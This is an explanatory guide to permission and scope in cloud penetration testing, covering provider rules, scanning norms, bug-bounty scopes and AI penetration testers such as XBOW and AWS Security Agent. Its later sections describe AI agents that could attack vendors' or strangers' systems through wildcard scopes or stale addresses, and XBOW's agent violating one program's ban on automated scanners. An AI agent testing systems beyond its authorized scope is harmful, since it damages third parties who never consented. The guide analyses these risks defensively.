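Microsoft permits some tests of its shared cloud services in advance. It encourages testers to try to break out of the shared containers in services such as Azure Functions, where software separates one customer's code from another's. Testers must stop as soon as they succeed and report what they found. Microsoft also suggests opening trial accounts to test whether one customer can reach another's data. A tester who owns both accounts can look for the flaw without reading a stranger's files.

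Managed services need checking one at a time. AWS doesn't let customers run penetration tests on Connect Customer, its call-center service, because of the "inherent risk of damage". A service offered through one provider may also be run by another company. According to Google's FAQ, Trifacta ran and secured Cloud Dataprep, which customers used through Google.

### What AWS, Microsoft and Google allow

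All three providers let customers test their own servers and applications without asking first. They differ more on the exceptions:

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own resources | No approval for listed services | No approval | No notice |
| Provider's own services | Outside a customer's permission | Some tests encouraged, with a duty to stop and report | Only where the customer's agreement expressly permits it |
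| Other tenants | Prohibited | Prohibited without their explicit permission | Tests may affect only the customer's own projects |
| Denial of service | Simulations through approved partners, within limits | Prohibited, but approved partners offer simulations | Disrupting other users is prohibited |
| Tests that need a request | Large stress tests, red-team exercises, simulated phishing | None listed | None listed |

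A red-team exercise is a longer test in which the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker. AWS asks for a form before these exercises, and for at least 14 business days' notice of stress tests that exceed its limits. Microsoft applies its ordinary testing rules to red teams, and those rules ban the use of other people's passwords, even ones that have leaked publicly. A tester who found a Pellworth supplier's password online would not be allowed to use it.

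Google prohibits customers from testing its services for vulnerabilities unless their agreement allows it, and applies the same policy to customers' AI agents. This policy is compatible with letting customers test their own projects, but the boundary between a customer's project and Google's services is hard to see in practice, because an attack on an application that uses a managed database also sends unusual input to Google's database software.

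A tester needs the tenant's consent even if the provider's rules allow the test. On Azure, an outside tester must have explicit written authorization from the owner of the resources, and Microsoft doesn't grant it on the customer's behalf. Pellworth's scope letter is therefore still necessary. The provider has usually already published its own consent, and if the letter covers the API, it should mention that consent.

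A cloud provider's rules also apply to tests launched from its servers. If a tester attacks Pellworth's API from a rented Azure server and the API runs on AWS, the tester has to follow the stricter of Microsoft's and Amazon's rules on each point.

Different rules can apply to services from the same company. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard but excludes them from its rules because they have their own procedures for reporting flaws. In China, Microsoft Azure still asks testers to request approval at least seven days ahead. The Chinese page also includes a statement, apparently copied from the international version, that no approval is necessary, so a careful tester would send the form anyway.

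### From approval forms to standing permission

AWS also used to ask for a form. According to *What's New in AWS Security*, the post that announced the original approval procedure, penetration tests normally broke AWS's acceptable use policy because they were often indistinguishable from real attacks. Customers used the form to tell AWS about a test, so that it wouldn't respond as if their servers were under attack.

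GeekWire reported that customers could wait up to a week for an answer. Microsoft dropped its own approval requirement for Azure on 15 June 2017. An AWS policy archived in March 2019 lifted the requirement for eight services, including virtual servers, managed databases and CloudFront, its content delivery network.

Providers still have trouble telling tests from attacks. Microsoft's automated systems sometimes flag legitimate tests, and the company may interrupt a test even if it is valid. It advises customers to keep their authorization documents at hand so they can answer quickly. In 2019, AWS gave customers 24 hours to respond to an abuse report and explain the cause.

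Dropping the form removed one chance to catch a wrong address, because an AWS employee reviewing a request could in principle have compared the target with the addresses in the customer's account. Under standing permission, nobody at the provider has to look at the target before the test begins. The 2019 terms made customers responsible for any damage their tests caused to AWS or to other customers.

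This seems a reasonable trade because the form existed mainly to prevent false alarms, and a week's delay discourages companies from testing often. An approval could also be out of date by the time the test started. But a tester can't treat AWS's general permission as evidence about a particular address. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* says that one customer's permission "cannot exceed the bounds of the specific customers' accounts and resources".

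### Outside parties that scan AWS customers

Many companies scan large parts of the internet without a customer asking them to. Insurers do this to estimate the risk of a break-in, for example, and researchers do it to warn organizations about flaws. None of them could get a scope letter from every owner. AWS's *Introducing guidelines for network scanning* explains how they should behave if they don't want AWS to treat them as attackers.

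The guidelines have four parts:

- *Observational:* The scanner doesn't create, change or delete anything on the systems it finds, or make them work less well. It may complete a connection or read the banner that a server sends to everyone.
- *Identifiable:* The scanner publishes the addresses it uses and gives system owners a way to confirm that traffic really comes from it.
- *Cooperative:* It keeps its traffic low, for example at one transaction per second for each service, and stops when a verified owner asks.
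- *Confidential:* It protects the results from unauthorized readers and verifies the identity of its users.

AWS may limit or block traffic that doesn't appear to follow its scanning guidelines. Following them doesn't give a scanner the owner's consent to do more than observe. A vulnerability scanner that submits attack patterns to a login form would go beyond what the guidelines allow, as would a penetration tester who uploads a file to show that a vulnerability exists.

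Normally the person requesting a scan has to prove control of the target, but with an opt-out, the person who wants to stop the scan does. Otherwise, anyone could have a competitor's servers removed from a security researcher's survey. An opt-out can also remain in force after the address changes hands. If Pellworth opts out for 198.51.100.24 and later gives up the address, the next tenant may be missing from the survey without knowing why. A scanner could avoid this by giving each opt-out an expiry date.

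### How the payment-card industry divides the work

The payment-card industry requires some companies to have scans, and the customer and the scanning company share the job of deciding what to scan. Merchants such as Pellworth must follow the industry's data security standard, PCI DSS. It requires a scan from the internet at least once every three months, according to WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed*, a copy of the requirement. An Approved Scanning Vendor, a company that the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) has qualified, must do the scan. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) says the scans apply to internet-facing systems because criminals can reach those most easily.

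The customer is responsible for the scope. According to *ASV Attestations*, a help page from the scanning vendor SAINT Corporation, the customer must include every externally accessible system that it owns or uses and that handles card data or could give access to it. If a scanning vendor notices a possible discrepancy in the scope, it must report the discrepancy and ask the customer about it.

Suppose Pellworth lists its main site and shop but leaves out the API. The vendor finds api.pellworth.example and asks whether it should be on the list. If Pellworth confirms that it is out of scope, the final report would count the API among the components that the vendor found but didn't scan because the customer excluded them. SAINT Corporation's *ASV Attestation Report* (2019), a sample for an imaginary coffee shop, has a line for this count. Whoever receives Pellworth's report can then ask what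 was left out.

This arrangement is sensible because Pellworth knows which systems handle card data, while the vendor may find a server that Pellworth has forgotten. Pellworth also has a motive to leave out a server that would fail the scan, and the vendor's search makes the omission harder to hide.

The arrangement does less to prevent the opposite mistake, in which a customer includes a system that belongs to somebody else. The standard covers systems that a merchant only uses, so Pellworth might add pay.pellworth.example, believing it has to. But Pellworth's duty to have card systems scanned doesn't oblige the payment processor to accept a scan Pellworth orders. The vendor and the customer are supposed to work out how to treat outside providers, internet service providers and load balancers (machines that divide traffic among several servers). That discussion is the best time to ask the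 processor for consent or for evidence of its own scans.

Each passing report expires after 90 days, while most scanning companies that rely on tokens set no such limit on their ownership checks. Still, 90 days is a long time to trust a list of cloud addresses.

### When an address or name outlives the tenancy

AWS's 2019 policy advised customers to verify all IP addresses before a test "to ensure current ownership", because a cloud environment changes so often. The following sequence shows what could go wrong if Pellworth added its API to the November test and skipped that step:

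1. On 5 October, Pellworth proves control of api.pellworth.example to the testing company. The scope letter lists the name and its address, 198.51.100.24.
2. On 14 October, Pellworth moves the API to a larger server with a new address and gives up the old one.
3. On 20 October, a dental clinic rents a server from the same provider and receives 198.51.100.24.
4. On 2 November, the test begins at 22:00.

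If the tester uses the IP address from the letter, the attack reaches the clinic. Using the domain name is safer only if Pellworth has updated its DNS record. Otherwise, the name also leads to the clinic.

Repeating the original check before the test may not reveal the problem. The result depends on the kind of proof and on which mistake Pellworth or the tester made:

| Check on 2 November | DNS is correct, but the tester uses the old address | Pellworth forgot to change DNS |
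|---|---|---|
| Token in a TXT record | Passes | Passes |
| Token file, fetched by name | Passes, from the new server | Fails |
| Token file, fetched from 198.51.100.24 | Fails | Fails |
| List of addresses in Pellworth's cloud account | Address is missing | Address is missing |
| Registry record | Names the cloud provider | Names the cloud provider |

(The second row assumes that Pellworth copied the token file to its new server.)

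The TXT record passes in both cases because it is attached to the name, which Pellworth still controls. A file is better evidence here, provided the tester requests it from the address the tools will attack. Fetching one small file won't harm the clinic if the address is wrong.

The list in Pellworth's cloud account is better still, since it shows which addresses the provider currently assigns to Pellworth. The tester would need read-only access to the account or a fresh export from someone who has it. An export from early October would contain the same mistake as the scope letter. Pellworth could also agree not to release any address in scope until the test is over, which is a small burden for a test that lasts five nights.

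Besides causing an outage at the clinic, the tester's tools may find a flaw in its booking system, in which case Pellworth receives a report on how to exploit it. A scanner might also send Pellworth's password to the clinic's server, because testers often give scanners the password of a test account so that they can examine the pages behind a login.

The alias for Pellworth's old campaign page is a dangling record, a DNS record that still points to a resource the record's owner has given up. Even before a stranger claims the abandoned name, an attack on it would reach the web service's own machines, and Pellworth has no right to authorize tests on those machines.

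A tester can report this flaw without attacking anything. A DNS lookup shows where the alias points, and Pellworth can check whether it still has an account there. Deleting the alias fixes the flaw, and the tester can then remove the name from the scope.

Some people deliberately look for abandoned names and addresses. AWS promises not to sue researchers who test its services in good faith, but it excludes certain activities aimed at other customers, including "IP or Resource cycling/churning". AWS doesn't define the phrase, but it probably refers to repeatedly renting and releasing cloud resources in the hope of receiving an address or name that somebody else's systems still trust. Whoever received Pellworth's old address this way could publish pages under api.pellworth.example until Pellworth corrected its DNS. They might also pass a scanner's file check for that name.

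### Effects on other tenants

A test aimed at the right server can still harm other customers on the same infrastructure, and a tenant can't accept the risk of an outage on their behalf. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, an earlier version of its rules, warned that the same infrastructure often hosts several customers' assets and told testers to avoid unintended consequences for those other customers.

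The danger is greatest in tests that send a lot of traffic. AWS's *Network Stress Test*, archived in July 2019, says that these tests sustain more traffic than normal and can accidentally exceed expected limits. They may then affect other customers, AWS's own services or systems outside AWS.

The *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy* permits stress tests from AWS's virtual servers, in which the customer sends a large volume of traffic to an application that should be able to handle it. It prohibits distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) tests, which use many machines to try to overwhelm the target. AWS may slow or redirect traffic when a surge exceeds 25 or 100 gigabits per second, depending on the route.

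For a DDoS simulation, the customer has to hire a partner that AWS has approved. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* sets these limits:

| Measure | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Data | 20 gigabits per second |
| Packets sent to CloudFront | 5 million per second |
| Packets sent to any other resource | 50,000 per second |
| Requests | 50,000 per second |

The packet limit is 100 times higher for CloudFront, presumably because a content delivery network spreads traffic over many machines. AWS can order the partner to stop at any time, and the customer bears the risk.

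For these simulations, AWS also requires the target to be in an account that the customer owns and that subscribes to Shield Advanced, AWS's paid protection against floods of traffic. Most targets must also be registered with Shield Advanced as protected resources. This registration ties the target to the customer's account, which gives the testing partner more reliable evidence of ownership than an address in a letter. A similar check would make ordinary penetration tests on AWS safer, and it could be automatic, so nobody would have to wait a week for an answer.

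Pellworth's shop needs a separate decision because its customers reach it through a CDN. If the test goes through the CDN, the tester needs to follow the CDN's rules. The CDN may also block the attack patterns, in which case the tester would learn little about the shop's own code. The tester could instead connect directly to the server behind the CDN. That would avoid affecting the CDN's other customers and probably find more flaws in the shop, but Pellworth would have to disclose the server's address, and the tester would have to verify that address separately.

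Cheap shared web hosting offers less separation than a virtual server. A bakery's website may run on the same operating system as several hundred others, separated only by file permissions. The bakery controls only its own folder and perhaps a database. If a scanner sends 200 requests a second to the bakery's order form, a florist's site on the same machine may slow down too. If a tester finds a flaw that lets them read any file on the server, they could open the florist's customer list.

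AWS's and Microsoft's rules don't apply to the bakery's hosting company, which may not have published its own. The designer should ask the company what it allows before ordering anything more than a superficial scan. If it refuses, the designer can copy the website to a separate virtual server and have the copy tested. Such a test would miss mistakes in the hosting company's setup, but the bakery has no right to test that setup without the company's consent.

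## Bug-bounty programs that publish a scope

In a bug-bounty program, an organization lists systems that outside researchers may attack and pays for the flaws they report. Many programs run on platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack, which publish the lists, pass on the reports and handle the payments.

In a bug-bounty program, the organization publishes a scope, which "informs the researchers what they can and cannot test", according to Bugcrowd's *Anatomy of a Bounty Brief* (2023), and the researchers rely on it. They can't prove control of the target with a token, as a scanner's user does, because they would have to break in to place one there. If Pellworth wrongly puts its payment page in a consultant's scope letter, one firm attacks the processor, but the same mistake in a public program could lead anyone registered with the platform to attack it.

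### What the platforms check about their customers

None of the guides and terms cited here for the four platforms describes a token check for the assets a customer lists. In HackerOne's *Asset Details and Scoping*, customers add assets one at a time, by uploading a file or through the API, and no step requires proof of ownership. At Intigriti, the customer's own administrators create the assets and add them to programs, according to Yannick's *Asset management*. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Assets to Security Programs* says that only people with the "Organization Owner" role can assign assets to programs. This restriction controls which of Pellworth's employees may list a domain, but it doesn't show that Pellworth holds the domain.

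HackerOne does have a token check, *Domain Verification*, but uses it for logins. A company must add a DNS record, meta tag or web file before its staff can log in to HackerOne through the company's own sign-in system. Pellworth would therefore have to prove control of pellworth.example before its employees could log in that way, but apparently not before listing the domain in its bounty scope for outside researchers to attack. The check protects HackerOne's own accounts, but HackerOne could extend it to scope entries with little extra work.

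The platforms rely mainly on contracts. HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026) make the customer solely responsible for the scope. A customer who requests tests of someone else's software, service or infrastructure must have all the rights required to test it and to authorize researchers to do so. If a third party makes a claim over something researchers did on the customer's instructions, the customer must cover HackerOne's costs.

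YesWeHack's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) also let the customer set the scope. They describe the listed systems as belonging to the customer or to third parties that have granted the customer "the right to use them". This wording is weaker than HackerOne's because it would cover the vendor's help desk, which Pellworth has a right to use but can't authorize strangers to attack.

Platform staff may catch some mistakes in a scope. HackerOne can reject a program that it reasonably objects to. According to YesWeHack's *Service Definition Document* (2025), a staff member helps new customers with "scope validation", and a kick-off meeting confirms the scope. The document doesn't specify whether validation includes asking who owns each system. The platforms may also do checks that they don't publish.

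Contracts probably deter most fraud. A fraudster who listed Pellworth's website as their own would have to sign up as a business customer and usually pay the rewards in advance. Pellworth might also see the listing, though this is less likely in a private program, which only invited researchers can see. But contracts do little to prevent honest mistakes. A Pellworth employee who believes that everything under pellworth.example belongs to the company will sign the terms in good faith.

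If the scope is wrong, the researcher bears much of the risk. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) say that HackerOne isn't liable for errors in a program's policy or for losses from relying on it. A researcher can seek a remedy only from the customer or from whoever else caused the harm.

### What a scope entry contains

According to HackerOne's *Defining Scope*, a scope entry has a type, an identifier, two eligibility settings, limits on severity and a space for instructions. One setting determines whether the program accepts reports about the asset, and the other determines whether it pays for them. The types in HackerOne's *Asset Types* include domains, address ranges, phone apps, source code and AI models. A wildcard entry usually has an asterisk in place of the part of the name that varies.

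Pellworth's first attempt might look like this:

| Identifier | Type | Accepts reports | Pays | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pellworth.example | Domain | Yes | Yes | No more than 10 requests a second |
| *.pellworth.example | Wildcard | Yes | Yes | No denial-of-service tests |
| pay.pellworth.example | Domain | No | No | Our payment processor runs this page |

Software can read most of a published scope directly. Tenable's *HackerOne Connector*, a guide to importing HackerOne's data into another security product, lists fields such as "asset_identifier" and "eligible_for_submission". The instructions are harder to process because they are ordinary prose. A program's general policy may also set limits that don't appear in any entry.

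HackerOne's report form shows a red warning for out-of-scope assets and won't accept reports on them. This saves Pellworth's staff from reading unwanted reports, but the researcher has usually already attacked the asset by the time they fill in the form. To protect the payment processor, the researcher has to read the exclusion before starting.

Copied scopes can lose their exclusions. *scope*, a tool that collects entries from all four platforms every ten minutes, keeps wildcards and full domain names in separate files. *bounty targets data*, a similar collection, warns that a program may include everything under a domain except one name. It advises researchers to check the program's rules before they report anything, but it would be better to check before testing.

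A wildcard can also stand for the end of a domain name. HackerOne and Intigriti both give "www.amazon.*" as an example of a valid pattern. If Pellworth listed "www.pellworth.*", it would match that name under every country's ending, including any that a stranger had registered. Pellworth would be inviting attacks on domains it had never looked up, including some that might not exist until years later.

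### A wildcard that matches a vendor's system

The pattern *.pellworth.example matches five of Pellworth's eight assets: the shop, the API, the help desk, the payment page and the old campaign page. Pellworth runs only the shop and the API, and the shop is behind a CDN. The table lists the payment page as out of scope but doesn't mention the help desk or the campaign page.

Suppose a researcher's software discovers help.pellworth.example. The name matches the wildcard *.pellworth.example, and no exclusion covers it. Software that compares only names would add it to the list of targets.

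A DNS lookup would show that the help desk's hostname is an alias for a software vendor's hostname. The researcher should then check Pellworth's policy for a rule on third-party services and look for the vendor's own rules on testing. If neither makes clear whether testing is allowed, the researcher can ask Pellworth whether the vendor has agreed to it, and not test the help desk until someone produces that agreement.

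Intigriti's advice supports this caution. In *How should I scope third-party assets in my bug bounty program?*, Barlow (2025) tells customers that an asset hosted under their domain isn't necessarily theirs to assess. They need written authorization from the third party before they list its system, and they should leave out tools that another company's bounty program covers. Intigriti treats flaws in a vendor's cloud-hosted service as out of scope unless the scope explicitly mentions the vendor, so Pellworth's wildcard would not cover flaws in the help-desk software, even though the name matches.

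This is a good default because it protects vendors that the scope doesn't mention. But it depends on the researcher noticing that a vendor is involved, and if a help desk is in Pellworth's colors, that may not be apparent until someone looks up the alias.

The vendor's rules may also treat a customer differently from the researchers that customer invites. Atlassian's rules allow only customers of its eligible cloud products to run security tests, and only on their own instances. If Pellworth's help desk were one of those products, Pellworth could test its own instance, but the rules don't clearly let it extend that permission to outside researchers.

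If Pellworth excludes the help desk entirely, researchers may miss mistakes in how Pellworth set it up, such as letting anyone read customers' complaints. Lennaert Oudshoorn, Intigriti's head of triage, points out in Barlow's article that reports of such mistakes are valuable because the company using the software can fix them without waiting for the vendor. Pellworth could ask the vendor to approve tests of Pellworth's settings only. The researchers would then need a separate test account and a rule against attacking the underlying software.

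Sometimes a vendor runs only part of a page. YesWeHack excludes the wallet and identity-check features from its own bounty program because third parties provide them. If those features appear on the same website as everything else, a list of hostnames can't exclude them, so researchers and any software they use have to read the program's written scope.

The safest scope is a list of individual names that somebody has checked one by one. HackerOne's *Scope Best Practices* advise against using one wildcard for different domains and encourage customers to list what is out of scope. But a large company will find it hard to list and check every name. YesWeHack's service document describes how the telecoms company Orange began with one web application and expanded over several years to thousands of subdomains, with wildcards among the later additions. A wildcard also lets researchers look for forgotten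 servers, which nobody could have listed. Orange's gradual approach seems sensible because a company can learn which systems belong to vendors before it opens everything.

HackerOne also offers "Open Scope" programs, which pay for flaws in any asset that the organization confirms it owns, even if the asset isn't listed. This rewards researchers who find a forgotten server, but the organization confirms ownership only after the test. If it says the server belongs to someone else, the researcher isn't paid and has already attacked a third party's system.

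Companies can also get automated suggestions for their scopes. The service described in HackerOne's *Asset Intelligence* scans a customer's domains every week, and HackerOne's AI system, Hai, recommends which of the discovered assets to add. Hai bases its recommendations on each asset's classification, apparent exposure, and frequency of change. HackerOne doesn't list the vendor's consent among these factors, so the employee who approves the suggestion has to ask about it.

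### What a safe harbor promises

Many programs also include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. GitHub says it won't bring civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also treats research that follows the policy as "authorized" under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The first of these two promises restrains GitHub, and the second is a statement of consent that a researcher could show to a prosecutor, much as Coalfire's testers showed their letter to the deputies in Iowa.

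YesWeHack's terms set out the limits more clearly. The customer consents to tests that follow the program's rules and agrees not to sue over those tests. It also waives in advance its own civil claim in case a public prosecutor brings a case anyway. The waiver covers prosecutions that neither YesWeHack nor the customer can prevent.

The program also can't waive another company's rights. Suppose a researcher attacks Pellworth's help desk, finds a flaw in the vendor's database and opens complaints from a furniture shop's customers. Pellworth may pay the researcher a reward, but the vendor and the furniture shop have promised nothing, and Pellworth had no authority to make promises for them. Either could complain to the police or sue.

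The published wildcard might still help a researcher in the UK, where an honest belief that Pellworth could permit the test would be evidence that the researcher didn't know the access was unauthorised. That belief would be harder to defend if the researcher had looked up the alias, seen the vendor's name and continued anyway.

In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbor for research on AI systems. Organizations that adopt it commit to supporting researchers whom third parties pursue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This support could be useful, but it can't stop a third party from pursuing a researcher. The safe harbor covers people who test AI systems and doesn't settle what an AI agent may test.

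### Why security.txt isn't permission

Many organizations without a bounty program still want to hear about flaws. The internet standard RFC 9116 defines a small text file, security.txt, that tells people where to report them. Pellworth's might contain only two lines:

```
Contact: mailto:security@pellworth.example
Expires: 2027-03-31T00:00:00Z
```

*DNS & Email Security Report for hackerone.com*, an automated check of HackerOne's website, notes that both fields are required. The expiry date shows when to stop relying on the information.

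The two lines give an address for reports but don't list the permitted targets, methods or times. A customer who finds a flaw by accident can report it to that address, but a researcher who wants to attack the login form still needs permission. If the file links to a policy that grants permission, the researcher should rely on that policy and its scope.

A security.txt file is also poor evidence of ownership, since anyone who can write to a web server can publish one. The scanning company S4E accepts the file as proof of control, but the file in its *How to verify an asset using Security.txt?* includes a token that S4E issued.

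The file can still help a researcher find the right company to ask. If help.pellworth.example serves a security.txt with the software vendor's address in it, the vendor probably runs the site.

### How XBOW's agent took in program scopes

In June 2025, XBOW, an AI penetration tester built by a company of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks researchers by their results. The company's *The Road to Top 1* describes the process. By August the tester was first worldwide, according to XBOW (2025). Both accounts promote a product, but *The Road to Top 1* also openly discusses some of the difficulties.

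XBOW began by collecting the programs' scopes and policies. These weren't always machine-readable, so the company used language models and some manual curation to interpret them. It loaded the resulting domains into a database and expanded them into subdomains, which it describes only as "a bit of 'magic'". Software then scored the targets by signals such as technology, login forms, number of reachable pages and defenses against attacks. It also compared the text and screenshots of websites to group near-identical copies, so the agent wouldn't waste time on them.

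It is unclear from the published account whether XBOW checked who ran each subdomain before the agent attacked it. The scoring signals listed there measure how promising a target is, so a help desk run by a vendor could score well if it had a login form and dozens of pages.

XBOW admits to misreading one program's rules. The program removed it because the policy didn't allow "automatic scanners". The mistake was about permission, not ownership. The organization may have owned every listed domain, but its policy ruled out that kind of tester, probably in a sentence that none of the structured fields captured. Software that reads only the list of domains would make the same mistake.

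XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. At the time of the account, programs had resolved 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as genuine but had not fixed them. They marked 209 reports as "informative", which generally means the report needs no action. Many of those had gone to programs that excluded third-party vulnerabilities or certain kinds of attack.

A third-party vulnerability may be a flaw in bought software that runs on the organization's own machine, so excluding a finding as third-party doesn't mean the agent attacked someone else's servers. For example, XBOW found a vulnerability in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 hosts. The figures don't separate these harmless exclusions from attacks on systems that a vendor ran.

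XBOW says its agent needs no human input and that all the findings were automated. But people helped to interpret the scopes, and the company's security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The review could stop false alarms from reaching the programs, but it happened after the agent had finished testing, so it could not prevent an attack on the wrong system. Having a person check the target list before the tests would have done more to protect third parties.

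Other AI testers have followed. Shinobi (2026) says that its agent led HackerOne's business leaderboard in August 2026 and that many AI products had already been used on the public programs by the time it started. HackerOne's May 2026 terms let each customer decide which tools researchers may use, so an agent allowed in one program may be barred from another. The researcher terms do cover HackerOne's own AI tools, making researchers responsible for checking the output before they use it.

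Some ordinary bug-bounty rules can restrain agents as well as people. One program on Intigriti limits researchers to ten requests a second and asks them to put their username in each request. An agent that followed both rules would be easy to recognize and unlikely to overload a server. If it tested something out of scope, such as the help desk, the vendor could at least see whom to contact.

Platforms are also checking researchers' identities earlier. They used to ask for identification before paying a reward, but paid programs now require it before a researcher can submit a report, according to a notice beneath Barlow's article. This makes it easier to find the person responsible for an agent, though someone who never submits a report could still use an agent to attack a target without an identity check.

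## AWS Security Agent, an AI penetration tester with an ownership check

AI agents that hunt for bug bounties rely on scopes that the target companies publish. AWS Security Agent, an AI penetration tester that AWS sells, tests customers' own applications, so AWS has to check that each application belongs to the customer. It does this mostly with tokens, as website scanners do. AWS also blocks the agent from reaching any address the customer hasn't listed.

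### From preview to AWS Continuum

AWS announced a preview of the agent on 2 December 2025, in one region, in Virginia. It made the penetration tests generally available in six regions on 31 March 2026. On 17 June 2026, AWS made the agent part of AWS Continuum, a broader service for finding and fixing security flaws. The tester is now officially called Continuum penetration testing, though the documentation often uses the old name. Continuum has since gained modules that deal with malicious open-source packages, attacks in progress and AI agents that companies don't know they are running, according to *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026).

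The customer supplies a web address and, optionally, login details, source code and design documents. AWS describes a test in four stages:

1. The agent logs in to the application.
2. Scanners map the application and pick out pages that look vulnerable.
3. Specialized agents work through a fixed list of attacks, then plan new ones based on what they have found.
4. Other agents and programs repeat the successful attacks to confirm them.

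The agent is capable enough to harm a target it attacks by mistake. In AWS's trials on a public set of 40 critical flaws, it exploited 92.5% when it could check after each step whether it had succeeded, and 80% when it couldn't. It exploited 65% when it used a language model trained before the set was published, which was less likely to have memorized the answers. AWS reports that in another trial the agent exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed flaws.

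Customers can't review the agent's plan in advance, because the plan changes as the agent explores. They can follow the logs and stop the test, but AWS says most tests take up to 16 hours, and few people will watch for that long. The target therefore has to be right before the test starts.

### The three ownership checks

AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes three ownership checks. The customer's administrator adds a domain and chooses one. Two use a token and work for public websites, and the third is only for private networks.

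In the first check, the customer publishes the token in a DNS TXT record. If Route 53, AWS's DNS service, manages the domain in the same AWS account, the administrator can choose "One-click verification" to have AWS create the record.

One-click verification removes a common opportunity for fraud because no token passes between people. Nobody can give Pellworth's DNS administrator a token and claim it is the activation code for a speed badge. But the administrator, who may know which systems belong to suppliers, may never hear about the test.

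With the second check, the customer puts the token in a file at a fixed path on the web server. For Pellworth's main site, the path and contents would be:

```
pellworth.example/.well-known/aws/securityagent-domain-verification.json

{ "tokens": ["<token from AWS>"] }
```

The file can hold several tokens because a company may register the same domain in more than one "agent space", the workspace AWS recommends creating for each application.

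AWS fetches the file over an encrypted connection and tells customers with public websites to install a valid certificate first. Someone who diverted Pellworth's traffic to their own server would therefore probably also need a fraudulent certificate to pass the file check. The precautions that certificate authorities take give some protection to this check but not to the TXT check.

AWS says the file proves ownership because only "domain owners or authorized web administrators" can create one. That reasonably describes who has control, but an authorized administrator, such as a bakery's freelance designer, may have no right to permit a test.

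The third check is for applications inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a closed network that a customer sets up within AWS. AWS checks that the application's name resolves to a private address, one from the ranges set aside for internal networks. This is meant to confirm that the target is inside a closed network, since private addresses can't be reached directly from the internet. It doesn't identify who uses the address, because thousands of organizations use the same ranges. The customer connects the agent to the network in a separate step that requires access to the AWS account.

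This is good evidence of ownership when a company runs everything in its own VPC. It is weaker if the VPC is linked to a supplier's network, because the supplier's machines may also have private addresses. AWS is stricter about names here than with the token checks. The target's name must match the full verified name, and AWS attempts the check at the start of each test, according to AWS's *Enable penetration test*.

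### What the agent may attack and what it may only visit

After verification, an employee can set up a test in a separate web application. AWS's *Create a penetration test* describes three lists that define where the agent may go:

| List | What the agent does there | Proof of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Target URLs | Attacks them | Required |
| Out-of-scope URLs | Doesn't test them | Not applicable |
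| Accessible URLs | Visits them to log in or move through the application | Not required |

The third list is for what AWS calls ancillary domains, such as Okta and Stripe, where many applications send users to log in or pay. The agent has to follow them there to test the pages behind the login. Pellworth can't put a token on Stripe's website, so requiring proof of ownership for these domains would make many tests impossible.

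AWS's network blocks requests to anything except the target and the URLs listed as accessible. A language model that misread its instructions or followed a link to a stranger's website would get an error. The block also applies to harmless requests. Classmethod's *AWS Security Agent で Cognito 認証を突破する* describes a test that ran into network errors, apparently because the login service's address wasn't on the list.

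The rule that the agent can visit an accessible site but not attack it may be harder to enforce. For the agent to reach a login service, the network has to let its requests through, and an attack on a login form can look much like an ordinary login attempt. AWS says the agent doesn't test these sites but doesn't explain what prevents it. Pellworth should therefore list only the ones the test needs.

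Other AI testers set their scope differently. In Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope*, the recommended mode starts from the URLs the customer lists and can add related systems, such as an API that the website uses. A stricter mode tests only the listed URLs. AWS's rules are closer to the strict mode, which suits a company like Pellworth that has other firms' systems under its own domain. However, AWS's agent won't test a forgotten server unless somebody adds it.

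### A vendor's help desk under a verified domain

The network block keeps the agent to the customer's list, but an employee may put the wrong name on that list. As with many website scanners, a TXT record or file for a domain also verifies all its subdomains. At Pellworth, this could lead to an attack on the help desk as follows:

1. An administrator verifies pellworth.example so that the company can test its main site.
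2. A month later, another employee sets up a test of everything a shopper uses, and enters help.pellworth.example as a target.
3. AWS accepts the name because the administrator has verified its parent domain.
4. The network lets the agent through because the help desk is on the list of targets.
5. The agent attacks the vendor's system.

AWS also monitors the agent's requests and ends all of an account's running tests if it detects abuse, such as an unauthorized test of a third party's system. But the monitoring AWS describes looks for requests outside the target URLs, and the help desk is one of the targets.

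AWS's advice on choosing targets could make this mistake more likely. AWS recommends including every domain in the application's "user flow", with subdomains for APIs, authentication services and content delivery. Companies often buy the last two from suppliers. On the same page, AWS tells users to put third-party services "outside your target domain" on the accessible list. Pellworth's payment page belongs to a third party but has a name inside the target domain, so an employee who read the instructions carefully could still put it on the wrong list.

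The old campaign page, with its abandoned DNS alias, is also covered. AWS reports that its incident response team has seen attackers scan DNS for such aliases.

Pellworth could avoid much of this by verifying only a single subdomain. AWS allows this and suggests using a subdomain where the customer has permission to create TXT records. If Pellworth verified only api.pellworth.example, nobody could select the help desk as a target without a further check.

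AWS could also limit a token file to a single hostname, as certificate authorities do. If AWS looked for the file at each hostname before attacking it, the help desk would fail the check unless the vendor's software let Pellworth publish a file at that path. Requiring a TXT record at each hostname wouldn't help, because Pellworth controls the DNS for all of them.

AWS advertises that the agent can test applications on premises and in other companies' clouds, so it needs an ownership check that works anywhere. For denial-of-service simulations, AWS requires the target to be in the customer's account. It could add the same requirement for penetration tests of targets on AWS, but its instructions for the penetration tester don't describe one.

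### Manual verification and responsibility for permission

Customers who have permission to test an application but can't complete any of the checks can open a support case with AWS and ask for manual verification. They have to explain the business purpose and why they are authorized to test the application.

This is more than most scanning companies publish about their manual checks. But the requester supplies the justification, and AWS doesn't specify whether its staff ask for a letter from the owner or contact the owner themselves. Someone who lied about a target could also lie in the support case, though only in writing and from an AWS account.

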